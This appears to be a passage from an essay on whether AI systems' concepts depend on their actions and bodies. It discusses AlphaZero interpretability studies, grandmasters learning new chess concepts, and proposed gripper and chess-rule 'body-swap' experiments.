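AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, so it chose the actions it learned from. It had the same legal moves as a human player and the same aim of winning, but it did not learn from human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could detect many human chess concepts in its network. A search for recurring patterns, done without labels, also found several that people could interpret. These concepts cannot have come from human writing or recordings, as a language model's boundary between hammers and sofas could have. They are better evidence for the selection claim, because the same moves and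 aim appear to have made some of the same distinctions useful.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero for concepts that people did not already have. They could not use ordinary probes, which need labels, so they compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred in a position with lines it had considered and rejected. They looked for a direction along which the network's activity was consistently higher in the preferred line, and favoured directions that involved few units.

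In an invented example with three units, the activity in one position is (2, 5, 1) for the preferred line and (2, 3, 1) for a rejected one. In another position, the values are (4, 6, 0) and (5, 4, 1), respectively. Only the second unit is higher for the preferred line both times, so it is a candidate concept. The researchers can find the concept without having a name for it, but they still have to check that the pattern isn't a coincidence.

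Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether each concept could be taught to another network. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept, and kept the concept only if the weaker version then chose the same moves as the full version more often in new positions. They also tested whether each concept was new by comparing the patterns of activity from AlphaZero's own games with those from human games, and kept it if the patterns from AlphaZero's games reproduced it better.

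Four grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied the moves AlphaZero would have played, and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four improved, by differing amounts. With so few players, practice at this kind of puzzle could explain part of the improvement. Giving other grandmasters the same puzzles without AlphaZero's moves would help to show how much of the improvement came from practice.

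These concepts are action-relative in that they distinguish positions by which sequence of moves works. An AI system can therefore develop unfamiliar categories of this kind without an unfamiliar body, and people can learn at least some of them. The study can't show what share people could learn, because the researchers had already discarded the concepts that the student network didn't learn.

Two players with the same legal moves can have different abilities. AlphaZero examines far more positions before each move than a person can. A sacrifice that pays off 15 moves later may win for a player who can work out what follows but lose for one who can't. Turvey's term "effectivity", meaning the ability that matches an affordance, describes this difference better than "body" does.

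### A body-swap test

Researchers could test whether the body shapes a network's categories by keeping the sensors and the world fixed, changing the effector, retraining the network and seeing which category boundaries move. Suppose a simulated arm works at a table with a fixed camera and boxes 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 cm wide. One network learns by trial and error to lift the boxes with a gripper that opens to 7 cm. Another starts from the same random weights and learns with a gripper that opens to 11 cm. After training, the researchers record each network's activity before the arm moves and measure how much it changes from one box to the next size up.

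| Training | Where the activity should change most |
|---|---|
| Gripper that opens to 7 cm | between 6 and 8 cm |
| Gripper that opens to 11 cm | between 10 and 12 cm |
| 7 cm gripper in a different colour | between 6 and 8 cm |
| Suction cup that can lift every box | at no particular width |
| Prediction of pictures of the boxes, with no arm | at no width set by a gripper |

Bisimulation makes the same predictions if lifting a box is the only thing that earns a reward. As in the earlier tests, the researchers would need several sets of starting weights and a measure of similarity chosen in advance. They would also have to apply the measure to several layers, since the gripper's limit might affect only those near the output.

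Changing the gripper also changes the data, because the wider gripper lifts more boxes and its camera records more of them in the air. The boundary could therefore move because the network received different pictures, even if choosing its own actions made no difference. As with the block towers, two more networks for each gripper could test this. One would learn by prediction from a complete recording of the first network's attempts, and the other would receive only the pictures. If the boundary moved in all three, the pictures alone would be enough to move it. If it moved only in the network that chose its actions, that would strongly support the learning claim.

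Among the robot studies above, Fan and colleagues' comparison of OpenYAM and Lite6 comes closest to this test. The grasp changed when they switched arms on the same task. But the same weights controlled both arms, and they compared movements rather than internal categories. The study of six non-humanoid robots likewise changed the description of the body without retraining the models.

Researchers could run a quicker version with OmniAct without retraining it, because it takes a description of the arm as an input. Just as Warren and Whang used a false floor to change people's judgements of gaps, researchers could give OmniAct a description in which Lite6's forearm is 20 cm longer than it is, while leaving the pictures unchanged. If the policy then tried to grasp distant objects from above, the description would be setting the boundary. This would show how a trained policy uses information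 about its body, but not how the body shaped its categories during training.

Chess allows a cleaner body swap, because changing the rules doesn't change how the board looks. Researchers could retrain AlphaZero with rooks that move at most three squares. Human players value an open file, a column without pawns, because a rook can control its whole length. With the shorter move, the network should give less weight to open files and more to how close the rook is to its target. Its concepts about bishops should change less, but may still change, because a bishop's value depends partly on what the rooks can do.
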